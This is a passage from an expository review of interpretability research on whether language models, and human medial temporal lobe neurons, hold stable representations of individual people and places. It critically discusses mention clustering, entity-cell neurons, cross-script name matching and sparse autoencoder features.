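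### Sorting mentions by entity

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, ran a similar test on entities. They used about 164,500 sentences mentioning 7,877 entities, with each name labelled with the entity it refers to. They tested GPT-2, Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and recorded each model's internal state at the last token of each name.

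They then averaged the states for each entity to find its centre, and assigned every mention to the group with the nearest centre. *Purity* is the share of a group that belongs to its most common entity. *Inverse purity* is the share of an entity's mentions that end up in its own group.

Suppose there are ten mentions of Georgia the country and ten of Georgia the state. Nine mentions of the country fall in the country's group, and so do three mentions of the state. The group has twelve members, so its purity is 9/12, or 0.75, and its inverse purity is 9/10, or 0.9. The researchers combine the two as

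F1 = 2 × purity × inverse purity / (purity + inverse purity)

which gives 0.82 here. The three stray mentions of the state are a failure of selectivity and lower the purity. The missing mention of the country is a failure of invariance and lowers the inverse purity.

Sakata and colleagues also ranked the cases by difficulty. An ambiguous name is harder the more evenly its uses are divided among entities. "Ohio" is easy because it meant the state 198 times and the river 12 times. "Oxford" is harder, with 26 uses for the city, 13 for the university, and 6 each for a town in Mississippi and a parliamentary constituency. For an entity with varied names, difficulty is the average number of letters one must change to turn one name into another, relative to their length. The final score is the area under a curve of F1 against difficulty, which is roughly an average over easy and hard cases.

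At their best layers, the models scored between 0.8 and 0.9 on ambiguous names and between 0.66 and just over 0.8 on varied ones. Llama-2-7B's scores show how the grouping develops over its 32 layers.

| States compared | Ambiguous names | Varied names |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, layer 0 (initial vectors) | 0.381 | 0.290 |
| Layer 1 | 0.808 | 0.473 |
| Layer 8 | 0.868 | 0.817 |
| Layer 16 | 0.844 | 0.761 |
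| Layer 32 | 0.877 | 0.635 |
| FastText (static embeddings) | 0.352 | 0.611 |
| A random vector for each name | 0.375 | 0.413 |
| A random vector for each mention | 0.666 | 0.003 |

A single layer is enough to separate most ambiguous names, probably because attention brings in nearby words that reveal the topic. Matching different names for the same entity takes several more layers. The network can match "Taugrés" with "Saski Baskonia" only if it has learned that they are the same team. That knowledge plausibly enters in the early MLP layers, where Geva and colleagues found most of the enrichment of names.

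After layer 8 the two scores diverge. The network still separates the two Georgias in its last layer, but its internal states for different names of one entity become less similar again. Sakata and colleagues suggest that predicting the next word interferes. Invariance is therefore strongest about a quarter of the way through this model, so a researcher who looked only at the last layer would underestimate it.

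All five models did much worse on entities whose names vary most. For Saski Baskonia, one such entity, Llama-2-7B's F1 was only 0.5.

### What the scores depend on

The score for ambiguous names is less impressive than it looks, because giving every mention its own random vector still scores 0.666. A likely reason is that each mention's vector is used to compute its own entity's centre, so when an entity has few mentions, each one tends to lie close to that centre. The test also seems to compare only entities that share a name, which leaves few wrong groups for a mention to fall into. The score for varied names is more informative, since random vectors score almost nothing on it. But GPT-2's best score there is 0.66, barely above the 0.61 for static embeddings, which don't depend on the sentence, so the good evidence of invariance comes from the four larger models.

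Sakata and colleagues gave each model every sentence twice and took the state from the second reading, because attention only covers earlier text and the words that show which Georgia is meant may come after the name. The scores therefore reflect what a model can do with full context. On an ordinary first reading, scores would probably be lower for an ambiguous name at the start of a text.

They also reduced each state from several thousand numbers to 20, because distances become uninformative in very large spaces. In 4,096 dimensions, random vectors reached an F1 of 0.99 on the full dataset, higher than Llama-2-7B's 0.93. In 20 dimensions, random vectors fell to 0.01, while Llama-2-7B still reached 0.91. However, the reduction method, linear discriminant analysis, uses the entity labels to find directions in which the labelled groups lie far apart relative to the spread within each group.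 The test then scored the grouping against those same labels. The researchers describe held-out data for a separate linear classifier, which scored about 0.9, but not for the grouping itself. They also generated the random vectors directly in 20 dimensions, so no baseline shows how much grouping the method could produce from random 4,096-dimensional vectors. The method probably did not create most of the grouping, because it had so many mentions to fit, but it may have raised the scores.

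Even so, the result concerns a different question from Ethayarajh's. Most of a vector can change from sentence to sentence while a small part stays close to one value for each entity. The reduction shows that such a part exists, but not that the model uses it.

In the first of two smaller experiments, Sakata and colleagues asked Llama-2-7B when organisations were founded and where they are headquartered, using each organisation's various names. On average, 71% of the answers agreed when the names were similar, compared with 39% when the names were very different. For example, the model dated the Red Crescent Society to 1934 but the Red Crescent to 1919. The researchers take this as support for the idea that scattered internal states cause inconsistent answers. Another possible explanation is that organisations with very different names tend to have at least one rare name that the model has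 little information about.

In the second experiment, the researchers inserted the state for a name into a question, a method called patching, and Llama-2-13B had to choose which of two entities the state referred to. The wrong option was always a near neighbour, such as Nissan for Tesla. With states from early layers, the model chose correctly about 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, so it can use these states to tell similar entities apart. But its accuracy on an entity correlated only weakly (0.18) with how well that entity's mentions grouped together, so the grouping measures at most part of what the model relies on.

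### Regenerating one name from another

A different kind of evidence comes from some of the errors models made when Morand and colleagues had them write out a name from a single internal state. In a random sample of Phi-2's errors, the state for "Rangoon" produced "Yangon", the city's current name, and the state for "Major" produced "John Major". A state that recorded only the spelling of "Rangoon" could not have produced "Yangon".

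Other errors in the sample are the names of similar entities. "Roberto Mancini" became "Carlo Mazzone", another Italian football manager, and "Wenchang" became "Changsha", another Chinese city. These states seem to encode the right nationality, profession or kind of place, but not enough to identify the specific person or city. This fits the finding that Phi-2 and the other models regenerate frequent names much better than rare ones.

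The same method works on descriptions. Phi-2 read "The City of Lights iconic landmark", and the researchers decoded the state at "Lights" from several layers. Layers 6 and 21 gave "City of Lights", layer 11 gave "Paris, the City of Light", and layers 26 and 32 gave just "Paris". At "landmark", the last layer gave "Eiffel Tower". In this example, the description "City of Lights" led to the name a direct mention would use, "Paris", by layer 11 of the model's 32. This one sentence was chosen as an illustration, so it does not show how often this happens.

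This method partly recovers just the spelling of a name. When Morand and colleagues averaged the states of all the tokens in a name, Phi-2 regenerated names more accurately, but it became harder to map the state of a landmark to the state of its country with a simple linear map. Information about how to write a name therefore seems to be partly separate from information about the entity it names.

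### The same concept in different languages and scripts

Sakata and colleagues used only English names. Translation is a harder test of invariance, because the words for one thing in two languages may share no letters. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, using common nouns such as "book" and "lemon" in Llama 2 7B.

They compared two hypotheses. On the first, the state for a word is the sum of a part for the concept and a part for the language:

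state("Buch") = concept(book) + language(German)

Under the second hypothesis, the concept and the language are inseparable, so the network has separate concepts for German "book" and Russian "book". The researchers averaged the model's states for one concept across German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. They then asked the model to translate a different word from French to Chinese, and replaced that word's state with the average. Averaging would keep the concept and blur the languages if the first hypothesis is right, but would produce a mixture the model can't use if the second is right.

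The model gave the Chinese word for the concept with a higher probability when it received the averaged state than when it received a state from one language. Averaging over several prompts in the same pair of languages did not raise the probability, so the gain came from mixing languages and not just from averaging out noise. Six other models showed the same pattern. The averaged states also let the models write definitions at least as good as those from a state in one language. This is causal evidence that different words for the same concept lead to states that the model uses in the same way.

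However, Dumas and colleagues studied only very simple concepts, and their findings may not apply to individual people or things. The word for "book" appears often in a model's training data in every major language, but a person's name may appear mostly in one script.

In *Same Entity, Different Script*, Gopal, Pravin and colleagues (2026) tested models on 601 pairs of names for real people, such as a usual name and a birth name or pseudonym. They asked whether both names belonged to the same person, and wrote the names either in Latin letters or in Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi. With questions in Marathi, Qwen2.5-7B accepted 35.1% of the matching pairs in Latin letters but only 8.5% in Devanagari. In both scripts, it rejected more than 98% of the non-matching pairs.

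A model can answer wrongly even when its states for two mentions are related. A probe trained only on the model's states for names in Latin script could tell matching from non-matching pairs in Devanagari with 93% accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of pair. The model's own answers scored 53% by the same measure. Adding one constant to its preference for "yes" raised that to 88%, so much of the error came from a strong tendency to answer "no".

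A simple comparison of spellings did as well as the probe, which suggests that the probe might have relied only on similar letters. Gopal and colleagues therefore made the non-matching names more similar, as far as their data allowed. A probe then scored 91% and the spelling comparison 80%. They accept that the remaining difference could reflect subtler spelling features or the familiarity of the names, rather than knowledge of who the people are.

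In one control, software converted the Devanagari names into Latin letters. This shortened them from 16.5 tokens to between 8 and 10, but did not reliably improve the answers. Using the conventional Latin spellings instead restored performance to its level on Latin names. The automatic versions matched those spellings in fewer than 5% of cases. The model apparently relies on forms of a person's name that were common in its training data, and has not learned a general ability to recognise the name however it is written.

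### When context settles a name too late

An ambiguous name can cause errors even when the network has a good internal state for each meaning, if it reaches the right one too late. *Racing Thoughts* (Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun, 2024) describes a conversation in which a user told Google's Gemini model that John was going fishing and walked over to the bank. Gemini correctly answered that there was water there, but when the user then asked whether John could use a cash machine at this bank, it said yes.

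They explain such errors by the order of events inside the network. In each layer, attention can only use what the previous layer produced at other positions. Suppose the state at "bank" only comes to represent a river bank at layer 25, but the words of the question draw on it in layers 10 to 20. The question then receives either an unresolved meaning or the more common one, and the correct meaning appears too late to affect the answer. Engineers call this a race condition because the result depends on which of two parallel processes finishes first.

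To test the explanation, Lepori and colleagues gave Gemma-2-9b-it a clue ("I am holding a fishing rod"), an ambiguous word and a question about the word's meaning. They asked each question in two versions, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no", and counted the model as correct only if it got both right. Adding up to five unrelated sentences sharply reduced accuracy. Blocking attention to the clue or to the unrelated sentences changed the results only when it was done in the first half of the layers. The model's final answer became readable around layer 20.

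The researchers then tried to repair the errors in two ways. They copied the state at the ambiguous word from a prompt without the unrelated sentences into the prompt that had failed. They also moved the state from a late layer of the failed prompt to an earlier layer of the same prompt. Both repairs raised accuracy far more than random noise did. The second also worked when they stopped the network from processing the moved state any further, which shows that the state was already good enough but had formed in too late a layer. These gains are upper limits, because the researchers searched over many layers for each pair of questions and counted any success. In some failures, the word never reached the right meaning in any layer they examined.

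The experiments did not include names shared by two individuals. One set of questions concerned countries, but its clues changed a fact about a country (the capital of Egypt is now Beirut), not which country the name referred to. The explanation should still apply to a name like "Georgia", since the network has to determine its meaning in the same way. It also suggests one reason reading a sentence twice may help. On the second reading, the clues come before the name and are available from the first layer.

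### How context can lead to a stable state

Sakata and colleagues plotted Llama-2-7B's internal states for "Georgia" and found that mentions of the country and the US state were mixed together at layer 0 but formed separate groups at layer 8. Which group a mention fell into depended on the surrounding words. Within a group, mentions from many different sentences were close together, at least in the 20 dimensions the researchers kept. The rest of the vector can keep varying, as Ethayarajh observed, without changing which entity the vector represents. The constant part might be smaller than 20 dimensions, perhaps even a single neuron, a possibility researchers have tested with aliases.

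Similar internal states might reflect similar texts rather than a shared concept, because texts about the same entity tend to cover the same subjects. Topic alone could hardly distinguish thousands of entities, many from the same fields, but it could explain much of the separation between the two Georgias.

An experiment could separate these explanations by placing names in unusual contexts. For example, an article about American football might say that a player was born in Georgia, "the country, not the state", and mention Georgia again later. If the model has a stable concept of the country, its internal state at the later mention should fall in the group for the country, even though the surrounding text suggests the US state. If its internal states mostly reflect the surrounding text, that mention should fall between the two groups or in the group for the US state. None of these studies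 tried this, and their labelled sentences rarely separate an entity from its usual topics.

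## Are there single neurons for individual people and places?

The part of a model's state that stays constant across mentions of an entity might be as small as one neuron. The model would then have a neuron that is active whenever the text is about Obama and inactive otherwise, and another for Paris. Researchers call this *local coding*. In *distributed coding*, a pattern of activity across many neurons represents Obama, and each of those neurons is also part of the patterns for other people, so one neuron reveals little about who the text is about.

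A local code is easy to read but uses neurons inefficiently. Twenty on-off neurons can represent only 20 people in a local code, one per neuron, while a distributed code can use all 2²⁰ patterns, or about a million. *Sparse coding* is a compromise: only a small share of the neurons responds to each person, and each neuron responds to only a few people. Neuroscientists debated these options long before anyone could look for them in a language model.

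### Neurons for Jennifer Aniston and Halle Berry

In 1967 the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski proposed that the brain has single neurons for complex things such as a familiar face. About two years later Jerry Lettvin, who taught at MIT, told his students about a fictional surgeon who cured a man's obsession with his mother by removing several thousand "mother cells", then moved on to grandmother cells. Neuroscientists adopted the term *grandmother cell*, but for decades they used it mainly for a view they rejected.

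The best evidence for something like single neurons for individual people and places came from people with epilepsy. To find out where a patient's seizures start, surgeons sometimes place fine wires in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory that includes the hippocampus and the amygdala. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from eight such patients while they looked at pictures on a laptop. The first session used about 94 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects. If a picture produced a response, the team showed three to eight different pictures of the same subject in a later session.

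They recorded 993 units, each either one neuron or a few neighbouring neurons whose signals the wire could not separate. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and on average to only 2.8% of the pictures. Of those 132, 51 responded to different pictures of the same subject, which was a person in 38 cases. One unit in the hippocampus fired at all seven pictures of Jennifer Aniston on her own, but not at other actors or at pictures of Aniston with Brad Pitt. A unit in another patient responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and her written name. It did not respond to pictures of Catwoman that did not show Berry.

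The Halle Berry unit comes closest to passing the invariance test because it responded to both her face and her written name, which have no visual features in common. It was unusual, as only eight of the 132 units responded selectively to both an individual and the written name, although the team tested names in most sessions. Another unit responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple. The patient had identified both buildings as the Sydney Opera House, so the unit seems to have responded to what the patient thought the building was.

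Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not conclude that each of these neurons stands for exactly one person. Eight of the 51 units responded to two different people or objects, and the sessions lasted only about half an hour, so the team could test only a tiny fraction of what a patient knows. They also argued that if each neuron responded to just one of the thousands of things a person can recognise, a hundred pictures would rarely include the right one, yet they kept finding pictures that produced a response. The Aniston neuron supports this, since the following day it also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*.

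Many neurons must respond to Jennifer Aniston, because a few electrodes would almost never hit the only one that did. A rough statistical estimate is that a million or fewer neurons respond to each familiar concept, out of about a billion in the region. Quian Quiroga and three co-authors stated their position in the title of a later paper, *Sparse but not 'Grandmother-cell' coding in the medial temporal lobe* (2008). He and others now call such neurons *concept cells*.

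Roy (2013), in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, draws the opposite conclusion from much the same recordings. He cites a neuron that responded to pictures of Saddam Hussein and to his name, whether written or spoken by a synthetic voice. He also describes an experiment in which the firing of four selective neurons controlled a display of two overlaid pictures, and patients tried to bring out one picture by thinking about it. They succeeded in 596 of 864 trials, so thinking of a person can activate these neurons even while a competing picture is on the screen.

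Roy concludes that the brain uses grandmother cells widely, but his definition includes neurons that respond to a whole category, such as animals or houses. These neurons would fail the selectivity test for any individual animal or house. One of his examples of a neuron for an individual responded to Oprah Winfrey and, more weakly, to Whoopi Goldberg. The two sides agree on most of the measurements but disagree about how selective a neuron must be to count as a grandmother cell. The recordings support a sparse code in which invariance is often strong and selectivity is good but incomplete.

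### The same person in different stories

The 2005 recordings used photographs on a plain screen, which gave little context, so they could not show whether a neuron for a person responds the same way when the surrounding story changes. Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025) tested this with nine patients in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses in the medial temporal lobe*. For each session they usually chose two people, at least one of whom had made a neuron respond, and wrote two short stories about each. In one story, the narrator visits the Iguazu waterfalls at Christmas and meets Jackie Chan, who compliments his shirt. Patients heard or read the four stories and then retold them from memory, 10 to 15 times.

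Of 737 units, 33 responded more to one of the two people (or, in five cases, places) while the patient was learning the stories. Only one of the 33 responded differently to the two stories about the same person. During retelling the team could analyse 22 of these units, and none differed between stories. None of the other 704 units showed a significant difference between stories during learning, so there was no sign among them of units that responded to a combination, such as Chan at the waterfalls but not Chan elsewhere. A decoder using all the units in a session identified the person in 84% of cases during learning. It identified the story in 46%, where guessing would give 50%.

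A lack of significant differences could mean that the experiment was too small, so Rey and colleagues ran equivalence tests to check whether the responses were close enough to count as the same. At least 95% of the comparisons passed. The patients also saw the same photograph in both stories, which would favour equal responses during learning but can't explain those during the retelling, when the patients produced the name without seeing the photograph. The result covers only familiar people and places in brief, simple stories. It also contrasts with work on rats and monkeys, in which hippocampal neurons commonly change their responses with the surroundings or the task.

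*Single neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly shift representations*, a preprint by Donoghue, Cao and colleagues (2023), seems to suggest the opposite. Five patients first watched a series of images and pressed a key when one appeared twice in a row. They then played a game in which they crossed a virtual beach, opened four treasure chests in turn and remembered where each item was. The images and items were everyday objects in one version and famous faces in the other.

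Some neurons that responded to images in the first task responded to the order of the chests in the game, for instance by firing more on the way to the third chest. In the object version, 17 of 69 image-responsive neurons did this, more than chance overlap would produce. In the face version, 18 of 102 did, which was consistent with chance. These neurons responded to images in general. The study also found neurons that preferred particular faces or objects, but they did not account for the shift from images to chest order.

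The two results are therefore compatible. Rey and colleagues found that a neuron's response to a person hardly changed with the story, while Donoghue and colleagues found that some neurons had an unrelated role in a different task. A neuron could respond to Jackie Chan in the same way in every story and also respond to the third chest in a game. It would pass a test of invariance, but other parts of the brain would need information about the task to interpret its firing.

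### Person neurons in an image model

In 2021 Gabriel Goh and colleagues reported similar neurons in CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with their captions. Their paper, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, describes one that responded to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and drawings of Spider-Man. Others responded to particular public figures. The neuron for Donald Trump was active for photographs and cartoons of him and for images containing his name, and less active for political associates such as Mike Pence.

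This closely resembles the human recordings, including the weaker responses to associated people. But Goh and colleagues identified most of these neurons from the images that activated them. That method provides evidence about the neurons' invariance and selectivity, but much less about whether the network uses a particular person neuron to produce its output.

### Searching a language model for entity cells

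Experimenters can record from only a few dozen neurons at a time in a patient, at sites determined by the patient's medical needs, but in a language model they can record from every neuron and alter any of them. Yona and colleagues searched seven models with 7 to 8 billion parameters for entity cells, MLP neurons that each respond to one entity. They used 200 popular entities from PopQA, a set of questions based on Wikidata. The entities were 48 people, 82 places, 6 organisations and 64 others, many of them films.

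For each entity they wrote short prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded the activation of every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. Because some neurons are far more active than others in any text, they rescaled each activation a with the neuron's mean μ and standard deviation σ over 399 generic prompts:

z = (a − μ) / σ

A z of 5 means that the neuron is five standard deviations above its usual level. They then gave each neuron a stability score for the entity:

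S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

The mean and standard deviation here run over the prompts about that entity, and a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. The highest-scoring neuron in the whole model becomes the candidate entity cell. With invented values for three neurons and two prompts, the score works like this:

| Neuron | z, first prompt | z, second prompt | Mean | Standard deviation | Score |
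|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 11 | 10 | 1 | 100 |
| B | 4 | 16 | 10 | 6 | 16.7 |
| C | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.05 | 0.05 | 186 |

A and B are equally active on average, but A scores higher because it is steadier. C responds less than a third as strongly, yet it scores higher than both because its two values happen to lie close together. Yona and colleagues also used two prompts per entity, and acknowledge that so few can make the result for a single entity unstable. Qwen2.5-7B, the model they studied most closely, has 28 layers with almost 19,000 MLP neurons each, or about half a million in total, so some neurons will give nearly the same value twice by luck.

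Luck doesn't explain most of what they found, though. They repeated the search in the version of Qwen2.5-7B further trained to follow instructions, and for 190 of the 200 entities, the top-ranked neuron was the same as before. A coincidence as delicate as C's would rarely persist after the weights changed.

The table of results for Qwen2.5-7B contains 197 different neurons for the 200 entities, so the top neurons are at least fairly selective. The score doesn't require this, because it never compares one entity with another. A neuron that responded strongly to the end of every name could have ranked first for all 200 entities, since the generic prompts that set its usual level need not end in a name (one is "The Eiffel Tower is located in").

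For 99% of the entities, the top neuron in Qwen2.5-7B was in layers 0 to 5, the first six of the 28. The two exceptions were "Power" and "Saw", both ordinary English words. Yona and colleagues note that the architecture doesn't force this result, and connect it with the early layers' role in forming a representation of the entity. But the scoring may also favour early layers. In the lowest layers, attention has brought in little of the surrounding text, so the activation at "Trump" can hardly depend on whether the prompt began with "The origin of" or "The role of". A neuron in layer 15 might respond to Trump just as reliably but vary more with the prompt, and would then score lower than an earlier one. For the same reason, the search is only a mild test of invariance to context. The prompts differ by one word or phrase, and "of" always comes directly before the name.

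### Suppressing and activating a cell

A neuron's steady response doesn't show that the model uses it, so Yona and colleagues multiplied each candidate's activation by a factor α while the model answered questions. Setting α to 1 changes nothing, and setting it to 0 removes the neuron's contribution. They tried values down to −3. They measured recall on a scale where 1 is the model's normal performance. For the lower reference point, they used its performance when an unfamiliar name replaced the real one.

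The top neuron for Barack Obama is number 10,941 in layer 2. At α = −3, recall about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. The model could still continue the text fluently. Across all 200 entities, 131 candidate neurons passed an automatic check for this kind of selective loss, including those for 56 of the 82 places but only 26 of the 48 people. The candidates for some famous entities failed, including those for George Washington, Berlin and China.

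The contrast between Obama and Trump is good evidence that the neuron is selective between these two names, because intervening on a neuron that responded to every American president would have damaged recall for both. It is weaker evidence that the model needs the neuron. If the neuron normally adds a·v to the residual stream, setting α = −3 makes it add −3a·v, which pushes the stream three times as far in the opposite direction. The model might recall Obama without the neuron and still fail when the neuron pushes it away from Obama. To show that recall depends on the neuron, an experiment would have to find the loss already at α = 0, where the neuron adds nothing.

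The second experiment tested whether one neuron is enough for the model to recall facts about an entity that the prompt doesn't name. Yona and colleagues took questions such as "Who is the spouse of X?", where X replaces the name. They inserted an average of the model's states for many entities at X, then set one neuron to a value taken from prompts about the unnamed entity. They counted an answer as correct if its first token was among the model's five most probable next tokens.

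This test covered only the 131 entities that passed the first check, with two questions each. Even with the real name in place, the model answered just 109 of these 262 questions correctly, so the comparison uses those 109.

| State at X | Correct answers out of 109 |
|---|---|
| Average entity only | 1.8% |
| Average entity plus another entity's cell | 1.8% |
| Average entity plus the right cell | 63.3% |

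One neuron usually did as well as several. Of the 79 entities in this comparison, 41 passed with the top neuron alone and 42 with the top five.

This result is striking, and the second control shows that not just any strongly active neuron would produce it. However, two features of the method may inflate the figure. First, for each entity, the researchers tried nine strengths, from 1 to 200 times the neuron's normal departure from the average, and reported the one that worked best. They acknowledge that this can be optimistic and say future work should use a fixed strength. Second, the upper settings push the neuron's activation far outside its range in normal text, as in the steering experiments of Ferrando and colleagues.

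The scoring is also generous, because it requires only that the first token of an answer appear among five candidates. Yona and colleagues note that a neuron could raise the probability of associated words without retrieving a fact. "Michelle" often occurs near "Obama", so a neuron that merely raised the probability of words from texts about Obama would make the model appear to know whom he married. The neuron also moves an existing average representation towards Obama rather than building one by itself, and the rest of the network supplies the answer.

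### A cell for the entity or for its name

Yona and colleagues suggest that the cells encode "canonical entity identity rather than surface token patterns". They tested this by changing how names were written. Most variant spellings and phrasings of "Barack Obama" had the same top neuron. "FBI" and its full form, which have no words in common, also shared a top neuron, as did "Paris" in several languages and scripts. A neuron that detected only one string of letters could not respond to such different forms.

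The researchers' own table contains evidence on the other side. Three pairs of entities share a top neuron in Qwen2.5-7B.

| Entities | Layer and neuron |
|---|---|
| Japan; Empire of Japan | layer 1, number 7,726 |
| Troy; Helen of Troy | layer 2, number 17,460 |
| Madrid; Atlético de Madrid | layer 2, number 10,473 |

One could defend the first pair, since the Empire of Japan was an earlier form of the same state. The other two are harder to reconcile with a code for individuals. Troy and Madrid are cities, but Helen is a woman from Greek legend and Atlético is one of Madrid's football clubs. Both names in each pair end in the same word, and the search takes its measurement at the last token. In the first two pairs, the word before it is also the same. For example, the prompts for the second pair read "of Troy" and "of Helen of Troy".

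The last word alone doesn't determine the top neuron, however, since Mexico and New Mexico have different ones. The word before "Mexico" differs, and early attention heads can easily bring that word in. "Jesus" and "Jesus in Islam", which PopQA treats as two entities, also have different top neurons. Most readers would take both to be about one man, so this is surprising on the identity view, but it is expected if the neuron responds to the last word or two.

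A related problem is that the list of entities includes *Cars*, *Seven*, *Up* and *Frozen*, films whose titles are everyday words, and the top neurons for all four passed the check for selective loss. In a prompt such as "The origin of Cars", an early neuron has little information beyond the word and its capital letter, so it may well respond to cars in general. Reversing it would still ruin the model's recall of the film's director, because the model would no longer process the title correctly.

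Neither intervention can distinguish a neuron for the person from a neuron for the name. Suppose the neuron in layer 2 represents only the name "Obama". Reversing it would still disrupt questions about him without affecting questions about Trump. Activating it at X would still turn "Who is the spouse of X?" into something like "Who is the spouse of Obama?", which the model can answer. The control would have to be someone who shares the name, such as Michelle Obama. If reversing the neuron left recall about her intact, it would be much more plausible that the neuron represents her husband.

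Madrid and Atlético de Madrid both passed the check for selective loss with the same neuron. Reversing that neuron damages recall about both the city and the club, but a control as distant as Trump would not reveal the overlap. An MLP neuron always writes the same vector, varying only in strength and sign, so its output can hardly indicate which of the two the text is about. Some other neuron, or the later layers, must distinguish them.

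The evidence best fits neurons that respond to a name in a form more abstract than its spelling. The neuron for Paris can respond to the name in Cyrillic or Chinese, and may still be active for Paris Hilton. The neurons' depth also supports this interpretation. In experiments by Sakata and colleagues, Llama-2-7B was best at grouping different names of one entity at layer 8, and most of these neurons in Qwen are in earlier layers, though layers in different models don't correspond exactly. An early neuron could narrow the possibilities to things called Paris, and later layers could use the rest of the text to choose among them. The neuron would then help the model recognise an individual, but the stable concept, if there is one, would be in later layers.

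A wider test of aliases could change this assessment. Yona and colleagues present their results for Qwen2.5-7B as three examples. Examples like "FBI" and its full form are informative because the two names share no words. Searching with descriptions that contain no part of the name would be better still. If "the 44th president of the United States" led to the same neuron as "Obama", the neuron could not simply be responding to the name.

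### Weaker results in other models

The instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B behaved almost exactly like the original, with 123 cells passing the check for selective loss. But the two models have nearly the same weights, so this is little evidence that entity cells exist in other models. The four models from other developers gave much weaker results. The table's last column counts entities for which activating the top five neurons restored enough of the right answer's probability, compared with no activation and with activating another entity's cells.

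| Model | Entities with selective loss (of 200) | Of these, recall restored by activation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

In Llama and Mistral, both interventions worked for only 5 of 200 popular entities. Activating a neuron worked better in OLMo, but reversing one also reduced recall about the control entity. When the team varied the names in these four models, the top neuron stayed the same in 30% to 50% of attempts. The top neurons were also spread across more layers than in Qwen and tended to lie deeper.

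The results were less clear even in Qwen3-8B, a newer model from the same developer. Its top neurons were again mostly in early layers, but the comparison between Obama and Trump was noisy, so the researchers illustrated selective loss with London and Paris, which separated more cleanly. Because they chose this example after seeing the results, it is weaker evidence. In Qwen3-8B, 42 entities passed both the check for selective loss and the test of whether the model could answer questions about them.

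Yona and colleagues suggest that the mix of training data may explain why Qwen2.5 stands out, and call for comparable experiments to test this. They used a single dataset, tested few types of question in their interventions, and chose popular entities, among which they found the clearest effects. Their method looks for one neuron at a time, so it could miss an entity that the model represents with a particular combination of ten. The weak results for Llama and Mistral may therefore mean that these models use more distributed codes, rather than that they lack stable states for Obama or Paris.

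The number of neurons in Qwen suggests that it also relies heavily on distributed codes. Its first six layers have about 114,000 MLP neurons in total, which also have to handle grammar, ordinary vocabulary, computer code and dozens of languages. English Wikipedia has around seven million articles, many of them about an individual person, place or work. A model of this size will have learned about far too many of these for each to have its own neuron in those layers. At most, a small set of very familiar names could have one. The others would have to share neurons, much as Aniston and Kudrow did in the patient's hippocampus, and finding them requires methods that can detect combinations of neurons, such as sparse autoencoders.

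## Do sparse autoencoders find features for individual entities?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can find an entity that a model represents with a combination of neurons, which a search for single neurons cannot. In 2024 this method produced a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a commercial language model, which became the best-known candidate for a stable concept of an individual thing. Later work has given several reasons to doubt that SAE features are units the model itself uses.

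### What the training rewards

An SAE computes the activation f(i) of each feature in the same way as an MLP neuron, from input weights and a threshold, with negative values set to zero. It then rebuilds the model's state h from a constant vector b and the directions d(i) of the active features:

ĥ = b + f(1)d(1) + f(2)d(2) + …

Training adjusts all these weights to minimise the average, over many tokens, of

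‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ f(i)‖d(i)‖

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with each feature's activation. The penalty includes the length of d(i) because the SAE could otherwise reduce the penalty by halving an activation and doubling that length. A larger constant λ makes the SAE use fewer features but reconstruct less accurately.

This objective does not refer to people, places or meaning. Researchers hope for interpretable features because any one passage involves only a few of the concepts a model represents. But the sparsity penalty also favours merging concepts that occur together. Suppose a model represents the Golden Gate Bridge by adding two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for suspension bridges and one for San Francisco. An SAE with a feature for each needs two activations of 1, which gives a penalty of 2λ. A single feature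 pointing halfway between them reconstructs the same state with one activation of about 1.41, which gives a penalty of about 1.41λ. An SAE with spare features can therefore learn one for an individual entity even when the model represents that entity only as a combination of descriptions.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from March 2024. In each SAE, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's states, leaving up to 35% uncaptured.

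Feature 31,164,353 in the largest dictionary responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. To check how selective it was, the researchers took about 1,000 of its activations and had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate from 0 to 3 how well each text matched the description "Golden Gate Bridge". The strongest activations were essentially all on references to the bridge. Some weaker ones were on references to other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and other monuments. A feature in the smallest dictionary was much less selective, responding to the bridge as well as the Eiffel Tower, the Tower of Pisa and the Sistine Chapel.

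To test the feature for invariance, the team used the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and removed any English in brackets. The bridge feature was the most active feature on average in every example. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the team had trained the SAE only on text. A feature that detected only the English spelling could not have responded to the other languages or the pictures. In a summary of the work, Anthropic says that features for entities such as San Francisco and the chemist Rosalind Franklin also respond to descriptions as well as names.

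These are only examples, however. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rigorously measure how reliably a feature responds when its supposed concept is present, partly because it is hard to collect an unbiased sample of texts about the bridge. Their evidence on selectivity is therefore better than their evidence on invariance.

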